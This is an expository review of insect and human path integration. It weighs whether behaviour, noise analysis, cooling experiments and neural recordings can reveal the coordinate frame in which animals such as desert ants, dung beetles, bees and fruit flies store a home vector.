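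Another possibility is that ants register their turns as smaller than they are. Merkle and colleagues get a good fit for bends of up to about 150° if the ant registers each turn at 0.87 of its true size. If an ant walks 10 m, turns 90° and walks another 5 m, this rule makes it turn about 9° too far when it heads home, close to the 10.4° error from the leak. But the rule fails for a full reversal. An ant that walks out 10 m and back 5 m would register its 180° turn as 157° and head off about 44° to one side of home, which real ants do not do.

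Wittmann and Schwegler explained the errors by proposing that path integration starts only when the ant is some way from the nest. The ant then measures the first leg as too short, which tilts the vector as a leak does. But a delayed start alone cannot explain the errors, because it would cause the same shortfall at every distance on straight trips. The ants in Sommer and Wehner's channels were nearly accurate over short distances and fell about 10 m short after 50 m.

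The ant may also have an accurate home vector but not follow it exactly. Sommer and Wehner point out that an experienced ant keeps foraging in the same sector around its nest. If it stops short, it will search mostly on ground it has crossed many times, where it may recognise landmarks. An ant that aimed precisely at the nest would often end up on the far side, in unfamiliar territory. Vickerstaff and Cheung add that the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* walks only half of its home vector under some conditions. On this account, the error is in the readout, not in the update rule.

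Better experiments could rule out some of these explanations. For instance, if ants under-register only fast turns, a channel with sharp left bends and gentle right ones should cause lopsided errors, which a leak would not produce.

Psychologists face a similar choice when they study people. In a triangle-completion task, they lead a blindfolded person along two sides of a triangle and ask them to walk straight back to the start. Encoding-error models assume that people misjudge the sides and the turn between them, then do the geometry correctly. Vector-addition models assume that people add the two sides as vectors but give one or both the wrong weight. In these terms, the scaled turn is an encoding error, and the leak is a vector addition that gives the older side less weight.

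A path with a 180-degree turn separates the simplest versions of these models. Its two sides lie on one line, so changing their weights can't produce a vector that points away from that line, but misjudging the turn can. A consistent sideways error would therefore count against vector addition with wrong weights. It would not reveal the coordinate frame, because a blindfolded person has to add up turns in any frame, and a misjudged turn can enter any of the four update rules. Evidence for weighted addition would not reveal the frame either, since a person could carry it out in Cartesian or polar form.

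### Error rules that are simple in only one frame

Every error rule can be translated exactly into every frame, by the general argument about re-encoding a state, but the translation may be complicated. Vickerstaff and Cheung doubt that all departures from correct path integration translate as simply as the leak, which shrinks the whole vector evenly and so looks the same along any axes.

Uneven shrinkage of the remembered home vector is simpler to describe in some coordinate frames than in others. Suppose that ants remembered north–south distances perfectly but lost east–west distances at the rate k. In geocentric Cartesian coordinates, this takes one extra term, −kx. In geocentric polar coordinates, it takes two, −kr cos² θ for the length and k sin θ cos θ for the angle. In an egocentric frame, the ant would also need its compass heading to determine which part of the vector to forget.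 Such errors would be reason to suspect that the ant stores an east–west distance.

How strongly researchers should suspect a geocentric Cartesian frame depends on how much they trust simplicity, since the translated rules all predict the same path. Suppose a researcher thinks that one in ten geocentric Cartesian systems would lose one coordinate faster than the other, and that one in a thousand polar systems would have the matching pair of terms. For this researcher, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of the Cartesian frame by 100. For a colleague who puts the second figure at one in twenty, it only doubles the odds. No recording of the ants' paths could settle which researcher is right.

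If an ant with an egocentric vector registers turns at 0.87 of their true size, one full spin on the spot misplaces home by 47°. A geocentric vector with a compass would be unaffected, because the compass returns to its original reading. But a geocentric ant without a compass could make the same error, because it also keeps a running total of its turns. The error would therefore be evidence of summed turns more than of an egocentric vector. Real ants seem not to depend on such a total, since Merkle observed that ants carried from a feeder in a dark flask still set off in their stored home direction.

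Even the leak may be more natural in some frames than in others. If both numbers in a Cartesian code fade at the same rate, the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. In a polar code, the angle would also drift towards zero, the direction the animal measures from, so the errors would depend on the direction of the trip. To shorten the vector without turning it, a polar system has to lose length while holding its angle steady. This would be an odd coincidence if the system stored length and angle as levels of activity, but not in Hartmann and Wehner's network, where the patch of activity that marks the angle need not move when it fades.

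## What random errors reveal

Two ants that make the same trip rarely head home in exactly the same direction or stop at exactly the same point. Researchers average this scatter away when they measure systematic errors. Vickerstaff and Cheung thought the scatter might be the best hope of finding out which coordinate frame an animal uses. They expected that working back from behaviour to computation would be "difficult or impossible" without analysing it.

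In *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain*, published the same year, they prove that only geocentric static-vector codes, such as geocentric Cartesian coordinates, can tolerate noise. If they are right, the four frames are not equivalent in a real nervous system, where some noise is unavoidable. The proof is convincing about which codes would work well in a noisy brain. But we can use it to identify the code an animal has only if the noise takes a particular form, and we can't establish that from the animal's paths.

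### Walking straight with and without a compass

The proof uses the mathematics of directed walks from *Animal Navigation*, by Cheung, Zhang and colleagues. A directed walk is a series of steps that a walker tries to take in one direction, with a small error in each. In an allothetic directed walk, the walker checks a compass before every step, so an error in one step doesn't affect the direction of the next. In an idiothetic directed walk, the walker tracks its direction only by summing its own turns. If it veers 5° to the left without noticing, every later step also points 5° too far left, and further errors add to that.

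Let L be the length of a step and eₙ the turning error at step n, positive to the left:

- With a compass, step n takes the walker L cos eₙ forwards and L sin eₙ to the left.
- Without one, it takes the walker L cos(e₁ + … + eₙ) forwards and L sin(e₁ + … + eₙ) to the left.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5°. The average of cos eₙ is then 0.9962, so a walker with a compass makes 99.62% of its intended progress on average, however far it goes. Without a compass, the average progress at step n is 0.9962ⁿ of a step, which adds up to no more than about 262 steps on average, however long the walk. For people walking without a compass, Cheung and Vickerstaff cite a limit of about 100 m.

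The difference shows up well before that limit. After 100 steps, the walker's root-mean-square distance from its target is about 1 step with a compass and 47 steps without one.

### How an error enters the stored vector

Cheung and Vickerstaff then considered the reverse case, in which an animal walks in a perfectly straight line but its nervous system keeps a noisy record of the walk. Input noise corrupts the animal's measurement of its heading or turn. Update noise corrupts each stored number whenever the animal changes it. The proof does not require noise of a particular size, but it does assume that the animal has a compass, because without one even the best code accumulates errors as an idiothetic walk does.

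Cheung and Vickerstaff assumed only that some noise enters at every update, and asked how it affects the steps already stored. They did not rely on an older argument that polar codes must be noisier because their update rule feeds stored values back into the calculation. Counting the operations in an equation is a poor guide to the noise in a brain, since a real Cartesian circuit might need more operations than the equations suggest.

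In an egocentric code, noise in the turning signal rotates every step taken so far. Suppose the animal keeps facing north but registers a left turn of 5°. A real left turn would shift home to the right relative to the animal, so the animal rotates its stored vector 5° to the right. That vector is the sum of all its steps, so the error affects the whole journey, and the next false turn rotates the vector again.

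In a dynamic-vector code, update noise has the same effect. A polar code stores a distance from home and a single angle. If noise shifts the angle by 5° during an update, the whole vector rotates by 5°, and the next update starts from the wrong angle. An egocentric polar code has both problems.

In a geocentric static-vector code, random errors don't rotate the stored totals. A compass error sends the newest step in the wrong direction, but it doesn't change the earlier steps, which are already summed along fixed axes. Update noise shifts x or y slightly.

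The table shows the difference for a three-step walk in which the errors are, in turn, 5°, −3° and 4°. It lists each step's direction error in the final record.

| Code and source of error | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian, compass errors | 5° | −3° | 4° |
| Egocentric, errors in measured turns | −6° | −1° | −4° |
| Geocentric polar, errors in the stored angle | 6° | 1° | 4° |

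In the second and third rows, the oldest step carries the sum of all three errors. In an idiothetic walk, an early error instead affects the later steps. The equations are the same if we number the steps backwards, so everything known about idiothetic walks also applies to these records. These records fall short of the true distance on average, and their scatter grows quickly.

### A thousand winding paths

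Cheung and Vickerstaff checked the proof by simulating 1,000 paths of 1,000 steps each, with random turns between steps that had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (5.7°). Four simulated animals, one for each standard frame, tracked the same paths using exact update equations. Their compass readings and measured turns had errors with a standard deviation of 5°. Every update also added an error to each stored number, with a standard deviation of 5° (0.087 radians) for angles and 0.087 step lengths for distances.

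The paper plots the average error against the number of steps, and the curve for geocentric Cartesian coordinates stays close to zero throughout. With the same settings, the directed-walk formulas give the following root-mean-square errors, in step lengths:

| Frame | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geocentric Cartesian | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Geocentric polar | 45 | 610 |
| Egocentric Cartesian | 45 | 610 |
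| Egocentric polar | 59 | 630 |
| *True distance from home* | *92* | *570* |

After 1,000 steps, each of the last three codes gives a larger error, by this measure, than assuming that the animal never left home.

Cheung and Vickerstaff's proof establishes how errors grow, but whether that growth makes a code useless depends on how noisy the animal is and how far it travels. They write that the three vulnerable codes become useless beyond a few steps. Even with errors of 5°, however, an egocentric vector is off by only about 1.7 steps after a straight walk of ten steps. With errors of 0.5°, it is off by about 5 steps after 100, and an animal that searches for its nest at the end of the trip could probably tolerate that error.

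Experimenters could measure how the scatter grows. If direction errors build up in the store, doubling a straight trip initially multiplies the scatter by about 2.8. If they don't, it multiplies the scatter by about 1.4. Random errors can therefore reveal whether each new error disturbs the animal's record of earlier steps, which a noise-free analysis leaves out. To identify the coordinate frame from this, we would also have to know that only one kind of frame protects the earlier steps.

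### Turns taken from compass readings

An egocentric code can protect them too, if the animal estimates each turn by subtracting one compass reading from the next, so that it uses every reading twice, once as the new reading and once as the old. This follows from the exact update equations that Vickerstaff and Cheung give for egocentric coordinates. In the main proof, every measured turn brings a fresh error, even when the animal works out the turn from its compass. *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain* leaves the use of compass readings to estimate turns to a supplement, as a special case.

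On the same three-step walk, compass errors of 5°, −3° and 4° make the animal infer a turn of −8° between the first two steps and 7° between the last two, although it walks straight. It therefore rotates the first step in its record 8° to the left and then 7° to the right. It rotates the second step 7° to the right and doesn't rotate the third, so the errors in the record are 1°, −7° and 0°.

These are the errors of the geocentric Cartesian animal (5°, −3° and 4°) with 4° subtracted from each. The error in every reading except the first and the last is added in one turn and subtracted in the next, so it cancels out of the total. However long the walk, the error in step m is its own compass error minus the latest one. The geocentric animal can't avoid the latest error either, because it needs its compass to steer. The same faulty reading takes 4° off its vector, so both animals turn towards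 home by the same amount.

An egocentric Cartesian code that reuses its compass readings tolerates update noise as well as a geocentric code does, because the noise shifts the stored position slightly without rotating it. Update noise therefore doesn't distinguish the two. An egocentric polar code is less tolerant because noise still changes its stored angle.

The cancellation depends on the animal remembering each reading exactly until the next one arrives. If the memory or the subtraction adds errors, those build up. That may well happen in a brain, which is a fair reason to doubt that any animal works this way, but someone who only watches the animal cannot check it. An accurate walk home is equally good evidence for a geocentric vector and for an egocentric one with a reliable memory of the last compass reading.

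### Noise has a frame too

The argument that a re-encoded system behaves like the original also covers noisy systems in general. Suppose the update rule takes a random disturbance e as well as an input u, and replaces the state z with T(z, u, e). A system that stores w = f(z) can replace w with f(T(f⁻¹(w), u, e)). If both systems receive the same disturbances, they behave identically, so they produce every possible path with the same probability. No amount of data on the scatter of paths can then tell them apart, even though the noise takes a different form inside each system.

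Suppose that an animal stores x and y, and that each has noise of 0.1 m. A sideways error of 0.1 m is an angular error of about 1.1° when the animal is 5 m from home, and about 11° when it is 0.5 m from home. A polar store with noise of 0.1 m in its distance, and with angular noise that varied in this way, would behave like the Cartesian one. (Very close to home the translation is messier, but it still exists.)

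Polar noise can also be described in Cartesian coordinates. If the animal is 3 m east and 4 m north of home, an error of 5° in its stored angle changes x by about −0.35 m and y by about 0.26 m. A Cartesian store could produce the same error if noise changed both numbers at once, in a fixed ratio, and grew with distance from home.

Most of the geocentric polar code's disadvantage in the simulation comes from the choice to add numerically equal noise to each code. An angular error of 5° (0.087 radians) and a distance error of 0.087 step lengths move the stored position equally far when the animal is one step from home. When it is 100 steps from home, the angular error moves the stored position 8.7 steps, while the distance error still moves it 0.087. The same numerical noise therefore produced much larger position errors in the polar codes.

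Cheung and Vickerstaff assume that noise affects each stored number separately and doesn't depend on how large the others are. This is reasonable if separate groups of neurons store the distance and the angle, as in Hartmann and Wehner's network. It is less reasonable for Wittmann and Schwegler's network, where the height of a single wave of activity stores the distance and its position stores the angle. Independent noise in each neuron shifts the peak of a low wave more than that of a tall one, so the direction is less precise near home, as in the translated example.

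That network counts as a static-vector code, so its tolerance of noise agrees with the proof. But an observer who saw only the animal's paths could describe the network equally well as a polar store whose angular noise falls with distance.

Other modellers also define the noise in whichever coordinates they use for the rest of the model. *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* adds a small error to each movement before summing the movements into a home vector, the kind of noise a static-vector code tolerates. *Differences in Visual-Spatial Input May Underlie Different Compression Properties of Firing Fields*, a study of neurons that track position, starts from noisy speeds and turning rates. The errors in its summed distances and angles grow with the square root of time, but after conversion to a Cartesian position, the error levels off at about 100 cm within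 ten seconds. The paper attributes this plateau to the conversion, though the simulated space also limits the error to 212 cm.

The noise argument therefore gives good reason to favour a geocentric static-vector code if two premises hold. The first is that the animal homes well over long distances, as desert ants plainly do. The second is that new, independent noise affects each stored number and each measured turn. This argument is stronger than the earlier ones from convenience because it explains why natural selection would favour such a code. But it depends mostly on the second premise, and the evidence for that premise has to come from physiology.

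The networks evolved with genetic algorithms offer only weak further support because the assumptions built into them may have favoured a geocentric static-vector code, as Cheung and Vickerstaff concede. Their later paper, *Sensory and update errors which can affect path integration* (2016), returns to the two kinds of noise and covers allocentric Cartesian and egocentric polar coordinates.

### Why a machine may escape the argument

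Cheung and Vickerstaff limit their conclusion to biological nervous systems. A robot typically stores numbers to 16 or more significant figures, and its algorithms add no random errors as they run. Cheung and Vickerstaff write that under these conditions the frames might perform identically because they are mathematically equivalent. A robot can also sample a sensor once and keep the value indefinitely without loss.

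In the special case, a robot with a poor compass could store its home vector in egocentric Cartesian coordinates and still make the same errors as a geocentric robot with the same compass, provided it kept each compass reading until the next. We therefore could not identify its frame from its accuracy. With so little update noise, storing the vector in polar coordinates would be about as accurate.

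*A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, which uses geocentric static vectors, points out that robots have noisy sensors and motors and that their control systems make rounding errors. Cheung and Vickerstaff accept that such errors could affect the frames differently, especially on long journeys or when a task needs extreme precision. But rounding errors are not truly random, and sensor noise does not harm an egocentric store if the robot reuses its readings. The premise that each stored number picks up fresh noise is mostly false for a digital computer, though it is plausible for a brain.

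### Where people's homing errors come from

Experiments on people show that scatter in their responses can reveal a lot without identifying the coordinate frame. In *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) tested 30 adults aged 19 to 26 and 26 adults aged 62 to 78. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and held a stick that an experimenter used to lead them along curved paths about 17.7 m long. The headset showed textured ground and infinitely distant landmarks, which indicated direction but not position. On most walks, participants stopped at four points, said how far away they thought the start was, and turned to face it.

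The researchers fitted a model in which a person's estimate of their location, x̂, changes according to

dx̂/dt = −βx̂ + αv + b + σξ

Here v is the true velocity and β is the rate of a leak like the one proposed for ants. The gain α is 1 if the person judges speed correctly, b is a constant pull in one direction, and σξ is random noise that accumulates. The model also adds noise to each report of distance and direction. To measure how much each source of error contributed, the researchers set it to its ideal value and calculated how much the predicted squared error fell.

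| Source of error | Share of squared error |
|---|---|
| Accumulating noise | 50–55% |
| Misjudged speed | 25–26% |
| Noise in reporting distance | 14–15% |
| Noise in reporting direction | 12–13% |
| Leak, and constant pull | under 3% each |

The shares need not add up to 100%, because the sources interact. Accumulating noise was also the only source that contributed significantly more error in the older group.

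The leak's small share of the error is surprising, since earlier studies of people identified it as a main cause. Stangl and colleagues suggest that the models in those studies had too few terms, so errors from other sources inflated the estimated leak. Participants in the earlier studies also watched movement on a screen instead of walking. Either explanation is a reason for caution about work on ants, where researchers have fitted the leak mainly to average errors and without a term for accumulating noise.

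Stangl and colleagues also tested whether noise builds up with time or with distance. Participants made some walks without the intermediate stops, which cut the average duration from 89 to 35 seconds over the same distance. Their final errors were very similar to those on walks with stops, and a model in which noise grew with distance fitted better than one in which it grew with time. The researchers conclude that most of the noise comes from people's sense of their own speed and direction, not from their stored estimate of position, which would get noisier even while they stood still.

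This reading is reasonable, but the kind of update noise that Cheung and Vickerstaff describe would give the same result. That noise occurs only when a step changes the stored numbers, so it would also stop when the person stopped. The comparison is evidence against the stored numbers drifting over time, but it doesn't show whether the noise enters before the update or during it.

The good fit doesn't favour a Cartesian store either. The model's accumulating noise has the same strength in every direction and doesn't depend on the stored location, as it would in a static-vector code. Stangl and colleagues compared it with noise that doesn't accumulate and with noise that grows with time, but not with noise that rotates the whole stored vector. Even if they had ruled that out, the fit couldn't separate geocentric from egocentric Cartesian coordinates, because noise of equal strength in every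 direction is the same along fixed axes as along axes that turn with the body. Their reporting noise is polar, with one error in the logarithm of the distance and another in the angle. Participants reported a distance and a direction, so polar noise suits the task however the location is stored.

Participants in this experiment pointed to the start but did not walk back to it, whereas most animal studies measure the walk back. In *Executing the Homebound Path Is a Major Source of Error in Homing*, Chrastil and Warren (2021) measured how accurately people reproduced distances and angles to test whether errors in taking in the outward path could account for errors in homing. They found that walking the path home is itself a major source of error. If the same is true of ants, the scatter of their searches around the nest overstates the noise in the home vector, and the growth of that scatter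 with distance partly reflects the difficulty of walking straight.

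## What anaesthesia and neural recordings add to behaviour

The arguments from noise depend on physical facts that an insect's walk does not reveal, such as which neurons hold the home vector and what disturbs them. Experimenters can learn more about those facts by recording from the brain or interfering with it. A simple way to interfere is to chill the insect to 0 °C, which puts it into a coma and stops the electrical activity in its brain. It can walk again soon after it warms up, and that walk shows what is left of any home vector it had before the coma.

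A cooling experiment still records only how the animal walks, so the equivalence argument still applies, and any damage that cold does to one code has an exact counterpart in another. The experiment can therefore favour one frame only if we also know something about how cold acts on neurons.

### Ants and beetles on ice

Two groups published cooling experiments in 2022. Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues, in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, tested Australian jack jumper ants, which forage alone and return to the same tree. Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues, in *Cold-induced anesthesia impairs path integration memory in dung beetles*, tested a beetle that shuttles between its burrow and a pile of dung. In both species, cooling impaired memory of distance more than memory of direction.

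Pisokas's doctoral thesis, *On the path integration system of insects* (2023), describes the ant experiment in full. The researchers caught ants at their tree, 11 m from the nest, and kept them in dark tubes for 40 minutes. Half of the ants spent the first 30 minutes in melting ice. The researchers then released each ant on a small platform in an unfamiliar sports field, filmed the first 20 cm of its path, and traced the rest with pins and satellite positioning.

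| | Not cooled | Cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ants filmed on the platform | 13 | 16 |
| Mean heading (home was at 100°) | 97° | 105° |
| Standard deviation of headings | 54° | 72° |
| Ants with a full path traced | 16 | 17 |

The two mean headings did not differ significantly, and neither group's headings were random. But the cooled ants took more winding paths. They got further in the home direction than ants caught at the nest, whose home vector was zero, but less far than uncooled ants from the tree.

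"Direction kept, distance lost" oversimplifies these results. With a spread of 72°, many of the cooled ants must have set off well away from the home direction, so only a tendency across the group survived. The main measure of distance is an index of how far an animal is likely to get, calculated from how straight its path is. A low value can therefore mean that an ant wandered, rather than that it walked straight for a short distance and then began to search.

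The ants could still walk and see normally. Cooled ants released at their familiar tree went straight home, presumably by sight. To test whether cold had damaged the machinery that updates and reads the home vector, the researchers let cooled ants of a Spanish desert species, *Cataglyphis velox*, run home from a feeder through familiar surroundings, caught them just before they entered the nest, and released them somewhere unfamiliar. The ants ran in the direction from nest to feeder, as expected if they had added the run home to a vector that was near zero at the feeder. This is good evidence that cold had damaged the stored vector and not the ability to use one.

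The beetle *Scarabaeus galenus* seems to take no notice of landmarks, which makes it convenient for such work. *Insect navigation*, Hempel de Ibarra's commentary on both studies, describes how Yilmaz and colleagues caught beetles arriving at a feeder and cooled them. After ten minutes on ice, the beetles walked in the right direction but stopped sooner than uncooled ones. After an hour on ice, they walked off in all directions. Yilmaz and colleagues also found that even without cooling, the distance beetles walked gradually shrank with time, though they kept their direction for up to an hour.

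### Half a vector still points home

Cold can reduce an insect's memory of distance but not direction whether the memory is polar or Cartesian. A polar code stores distance and direction separately, and the distance store could be more sensitive to cold. In a Cartesian code, the same result could occur if cold shrank both coordinates by the same proportion. Suppose an animal is 3 m east and 4 m north of home, and cold halves its stored coordinates from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2). Its remembered distance from home falls from 5 m to 2.5 m, while the remembered direction stays at 53.1° north of east. The loss looks selective only because we describe the walk by distance and direction, when cold has in fact reduced both stored coordinates.

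*The insect brain*, the researchers' account for general readers in The Conversation, explains the result this way and adds, "It seems that insects have been using Cartesian coordinate systems". That claim is too strong, because a polar store that lost half its distance and kept its angle would produce the same walk, as would the frame-neutral leak.

As with the leak, an assumption about the store could distinguish between the coordinate frames. If cold halved a stored angle as well as a stored distance, 5 m and 53.1° would become 2.5 m and 26.6°. The ants' mean heading did not halve, which counts against a polar store of that kind, but not against one like Hartmann and Wehner's, where the position of the active neurons encodes the angle.

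Using a single nest is another limitation. If the ants measured angles from a direction close to their home direction, even a fading angle would hardly have changed. Cooling ants from nests in several directions would be a better test. This seems feasible, because Pisokas reproduces earlier paths in which uncooled ants from seven nests set off in different directions from one release point.

Because distance and direction both shape the walk home, Hempel de Ibarra doubts that they are stored separately. This reason is weak by itself, since a polar code also supplies both to the steering rule.

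### Three ways to damage a memory

Pisokas simulated the damage in a model of the home vector with eight memory units, whose directions are spaced 45° apart. This is a static-vector code with more axes than it needs. The table shows how such units could hold the position (3, 4). Each value is 10 plus the animal's distance from home along that unit's direction. The 10 is added because neurons cannot fire at negative rates.

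| | E | NE | N | NW | W | SW | S | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| All values halved | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 taken from each | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Half the difference between the east and west units gives x, and half the difference between the north and south units gives y. Halving every unit reduces x and y from 3 and 4 to 1.5 and 2. Subtracting 4 from every unit leaves them unchanged, because the subtraction cancels in each difference. Subtraction changes x and y only when it pushes some units down to zero, and here subtracting 15 or more makes both zero.

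The simulations compared proportional loss, subtractive loss and random noise added to each unit, using 100 simulated walks for each amount of damage. A proportional loss of 80–85% came closest to reproducing the cooled ants' behaviour. Subtraction had no effect at first and then abruptly destroyed the vector, so it matched the ants only within a narrow range. Small amounts of noise had no effect, but larger amounts often sent the simulated ant straight in the wrong direction.

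The case against added noise is good, because noise made the modelled paths straighter, while the real ants' paths became more winding. The case against subtraction is weaker, because subtraction can fit the results, but only if 30 minutes of ice happened to remove just the right amount. Cooling ants for different lengths of time would test this, since a proportional loss should build up gradually and a subtractive one should appear suddenly.

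The good fit also depends on an assumption about steering. The original circuit model did not reproduce the paths of real ants, so Pisokas added steering noise that grows as the stored vector gets shorter, and tuned the noise to match uncooled ants from the tree and from the nest. The simulated ants wander after an 85% loss partly because of this noise in the readout.

Every simulation used the same eight-unit code, and none tested a polar alternative. A polar memory that lost 85% of its distance, with the same steering noise, would produce the same paths. The simulations therefore give some evidence about how cold damages the vector, but they do not identify its coordinates.

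### After an hour on ice

A single shrinking vector predicts the same order of events as a separate, hardier direction store that eventually fails, so the disoriented beetles don't show that such a store exists. Angular noise grows near home because a given error changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. The same happens here, except that the stored vector is short while the animal is still far away. Once cold has shrunk a 5 m vector to 0.05 m, an error of 0.1 m can point it in any direction.

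The beetles' results therefore fit both accounts, but they rule out a direction memory that cold does not affect. Ellendula (2022), in *The Effect of Locomotion and Cold Induced Anaesthesia on Directional Memories*, found that another dung beetle, *Kheper lamarcki*, lost its direction completely after 30 minutes of cooling, although uncooled beetles could remember it for up to two hours. This species rolls its ball away from the dung in a straight line, so its memory may differ from a home vector.

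The opposite pattern, in which cooled insects walked the full distance in random directions, would have been more informative. A Cartesian store could produce it, but only if the errors in x and y rotated the vector without changing its length. A polar store with a damaged angle would have been a much simpler explanation.

Cooling experiments have revealed more about how the memory is physically stored than about its coordinates. In many models, neurons store the home vector by keeping one another active. Thirty minutes without electrical activity should erase such a memory completely, whereas a memory stored as lasting structural changes in the connections between neurons should survive. The ants' partial memory loss fits neither prediction. Pisokas suggests a molecular process that neural activity starts and that then persists for hours, but no experiment has yet identified it.

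Research on ants kept waiting at normal temperatures also counts against one kind of activity-based memory, the bump attractor, in which a patch of activity marks a value by its position along a row of neurons. *Can the Insect Path Integration Memory be a Bump Attractor?* (Schwanitz, 2022) summarises work by Pisokas and Hennig. Noise makes such a patch drift in either direction, so ants should overshoot as often as they stop short, but real ants stop shorter the longer they wait. The network would also need an implausible number of neurons, such as 47,000, to keep the drift as slow as the ants' loss of accuracy, when a fruit fly's whole brain has about 200,000.

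These findings are a problem for Hartmann and Wehner's polar network, which holds its angle as a patch of this kind. Pisokas and Hennig simulated eight such memories, one for each direction, so the findings are equally a problem for a static-vector code built that way.

### Vectors as waves of activity

The eight values in the table rise and fall like a sine wave around the compass. Neurons in the central complex, a navigation centre in the middle of the insect brain, represent directions with patterns of this shape. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) explains that each neuron has a preferred direction, and that its activity follows the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one the animal is representing. This cosine is the length of the represented direction's projection onto the neuron's preferred direction, so the neurons are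 a set of axes and their activities are coordinates.

Because firing rates cannot be negative, covering the plane requires at least three axes, with less than 180° between neighbours. They need not be evenly spaced.

As in Wittmann and Schwegler's network, an observer can read the same wave as Cartesian coordinates or, from its height and the position of its peak, as a distance and an angle. The observer therefore cannot tell from a recording of the wave alone whether the brain uses Cartesian or polar coordinates. The way the rest of the circuit processes the wave can distinguish the two.

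Suppose the animal at (3, 4) walks 2 m north. The north unit gains 2, the northeast and northwest units gain 1.4 each, the southern units lose the same amounts, and the east and west units do not change. Each unit can update without input from the others. Adding two waves, unit by unit, adds the two vectors. *A model of cue integration as vector summation in the insect brain* (2023) uses this property to combine several compass cues into one heading. If the central complex updates its memory this way, there is good reason to call the code a static-vector code, even though an angle and a distance can also be read from it.

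A modeller can also replace the whole wave with one complex number, as *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass* (2025) does. That model multiplies heading by speed to get a velocity, which then updates the memory. A complex number can be written in Cartesian or polar form, so the notation doesn't show which coordinates the insect uses.

The wiring is similarly hard to infer from behaviour. Mitchell and Webb derived five rules for circuits that turn an animal towards a goal, then built a deliberately odd circuit that satisfied them, with compass neurons at 10°, 90°, 200° and 350° and unequal numbers of neurons for left and right turns. After a computer search tuned its connection strengths to match the steering output of a model of the fly's circuit, it could also follow a changing goal. We can predict the steering from the wiring, but many different wirings would produce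 much the same steering.

### What researchers have recorded

Recordings in fruit flies have identified several of the signals that path integration needs. EPG neurons act as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves round as the fly turns. Other cells combine heading with speed. Another group tracks the fly's direction of travel, which can differ from its heading when wind pushes the fly sideways. The circuit computes this direction by splitting the fly's movement into components along four body-centred axes and rotating them into a frame fixed to the outside world.

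The heading and travelling-direction signals make a geocentric home vector more plausible, because the brain already represents movement in the form such a vector needs. But neither signal is a home vector, which has to retain the sum of the earlier steps. A fly can have the same heading and travelling direction at 1 m from home as at 100 m.

For bees, much of the argument comes from a circuit model that Stone and colleagues published in 2017. As Pisokas describes it, the model combines heading and speed signals in eight columns of the central complex, where memory units add them up. The model's heading and speed neurons are based on anatomy and recordings, but its memory units are a proposal about what the columns do with those signals.

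Behaviour suggests that bees store more than one such vector. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, let bumblebees forage for three days in a round arena with polarised light overhead as their compass. They then rotated the light by 90°, so the old memory and a new outward walk pointed along different axes. At first the bees mostly ran home along the old axis, but over ten trips they shifted to the new one.

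The researchers next carried 13 of the retrained bees straight from hive to feeder, so the bees had no outward walk to add up. They still ran mainly along the new axis, and sometimes searched where the old memory would have led them. A bee can therefore keep at least two vectors in long-term memory besides its current running total. The experiment shows how many vectors the behaviour requires but not their coordinates, and the neurons that would store them remain hypothetical.

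As of 2026, there appears to be no published recording of the home-vector memory itself in an insect. Such a recording could partly settle which coordinate frame the insect uses. An experimenter could record from the memory neurons while turning the animal on the spot at some distance from home. Their activity would change with every turn if the memory were egocentric, but stay the same if it were geocentric.

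Silencing selected neurons could help with the rest. If we silenced the east and west units in the table, the sum over the other six would give half the true x and the full y, shifting the stored direction from 53.1° to 69.4°. An animal due north of home would make no error, and one due east would lose half its distance but keep its direction. Damage to a separate distance store would instead shorten every vector by the same fraction. We could therefore learn about the frame from behaviour, because we would know which neurons we had silenced.

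### A memory inferred from a fly's path

In a simpler case, researchers have used behaviour to make a successful prediction about neurons. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, studied how fruit flies follow a smell. They tethered each fly on a floating ball in the dark, and a nozzle supplied wind from a constant direction in a virtual world. Whenever the fly entered a virtual corridor, usually 50 mm wide, the air smelled of cider vinegar.

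The flies followed one edge of the odour corridor, leaving it after about five seconds on average, wandering outside, and then coming back. Their returns were shorter and straighter than their outward paths. Simulated flies that made the same steps and turns in random order took much longer routes.

The researchers then let flies follow an odour corridor for ten minutes and removed it while the flies were outside. The flies kept heading in the direction that used to bring them back, even hundreds of millimetres from their last contact with the odour, and did not search around the place where they had lost it. They seemed to remember the direction to the edge but not the distance, which a home vector also contains.

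Siliciano and colleagues used only the paths to build a model with two states, leaving and returning. Whenever the simulated fly enters the smell, it blends its current heading into a remembered entry direction, which later guides its return. A separate exit direction guides its departure. The model reproduced the statistics of the real paths, and removing the entry memory made it perform worse for every orientation of the corridor.

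This led to the testable claim that, before a fly turns back, something in its brain should already indicate the direction of the edge while its compass still indicates the direction it is facing. The likely place was a group of neurons called FC2 cells, which earlier work had linked to goals. The researchers recorded FC2 and compass cells simultaneously in six flies. The FC2 activity began to point towards the edge several seconds before the flies turned that way. Silencing either group of neurons made the flies worse at following the edge.

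The success came from predicting which information is present and when. The paths could not identify the frame, because a model that stored the edge's direction relative to the body and updated it at every turn would produce the same paths. The recordings are evidence about the frame, because the FC2 cells signalled the edge on the same wind-anchored scale as the compass. But these cells may only read out the memory. Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the memory itself is a wave-shaped pattern in the strengths of connections onto such cells, though they have not observed this pattern.

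The evidence for the exit memory was weaker. The researchers found no sign of it in the FC2 cells, and the simulated flies could follow the edge without continually updating this memory. Other neurons may hold it, or flies may turn upwind when they smell vinegar and need no memory to leave. The model that fitted the paths contained both memories, and only the recordings gave a reason to trust one more than the other.

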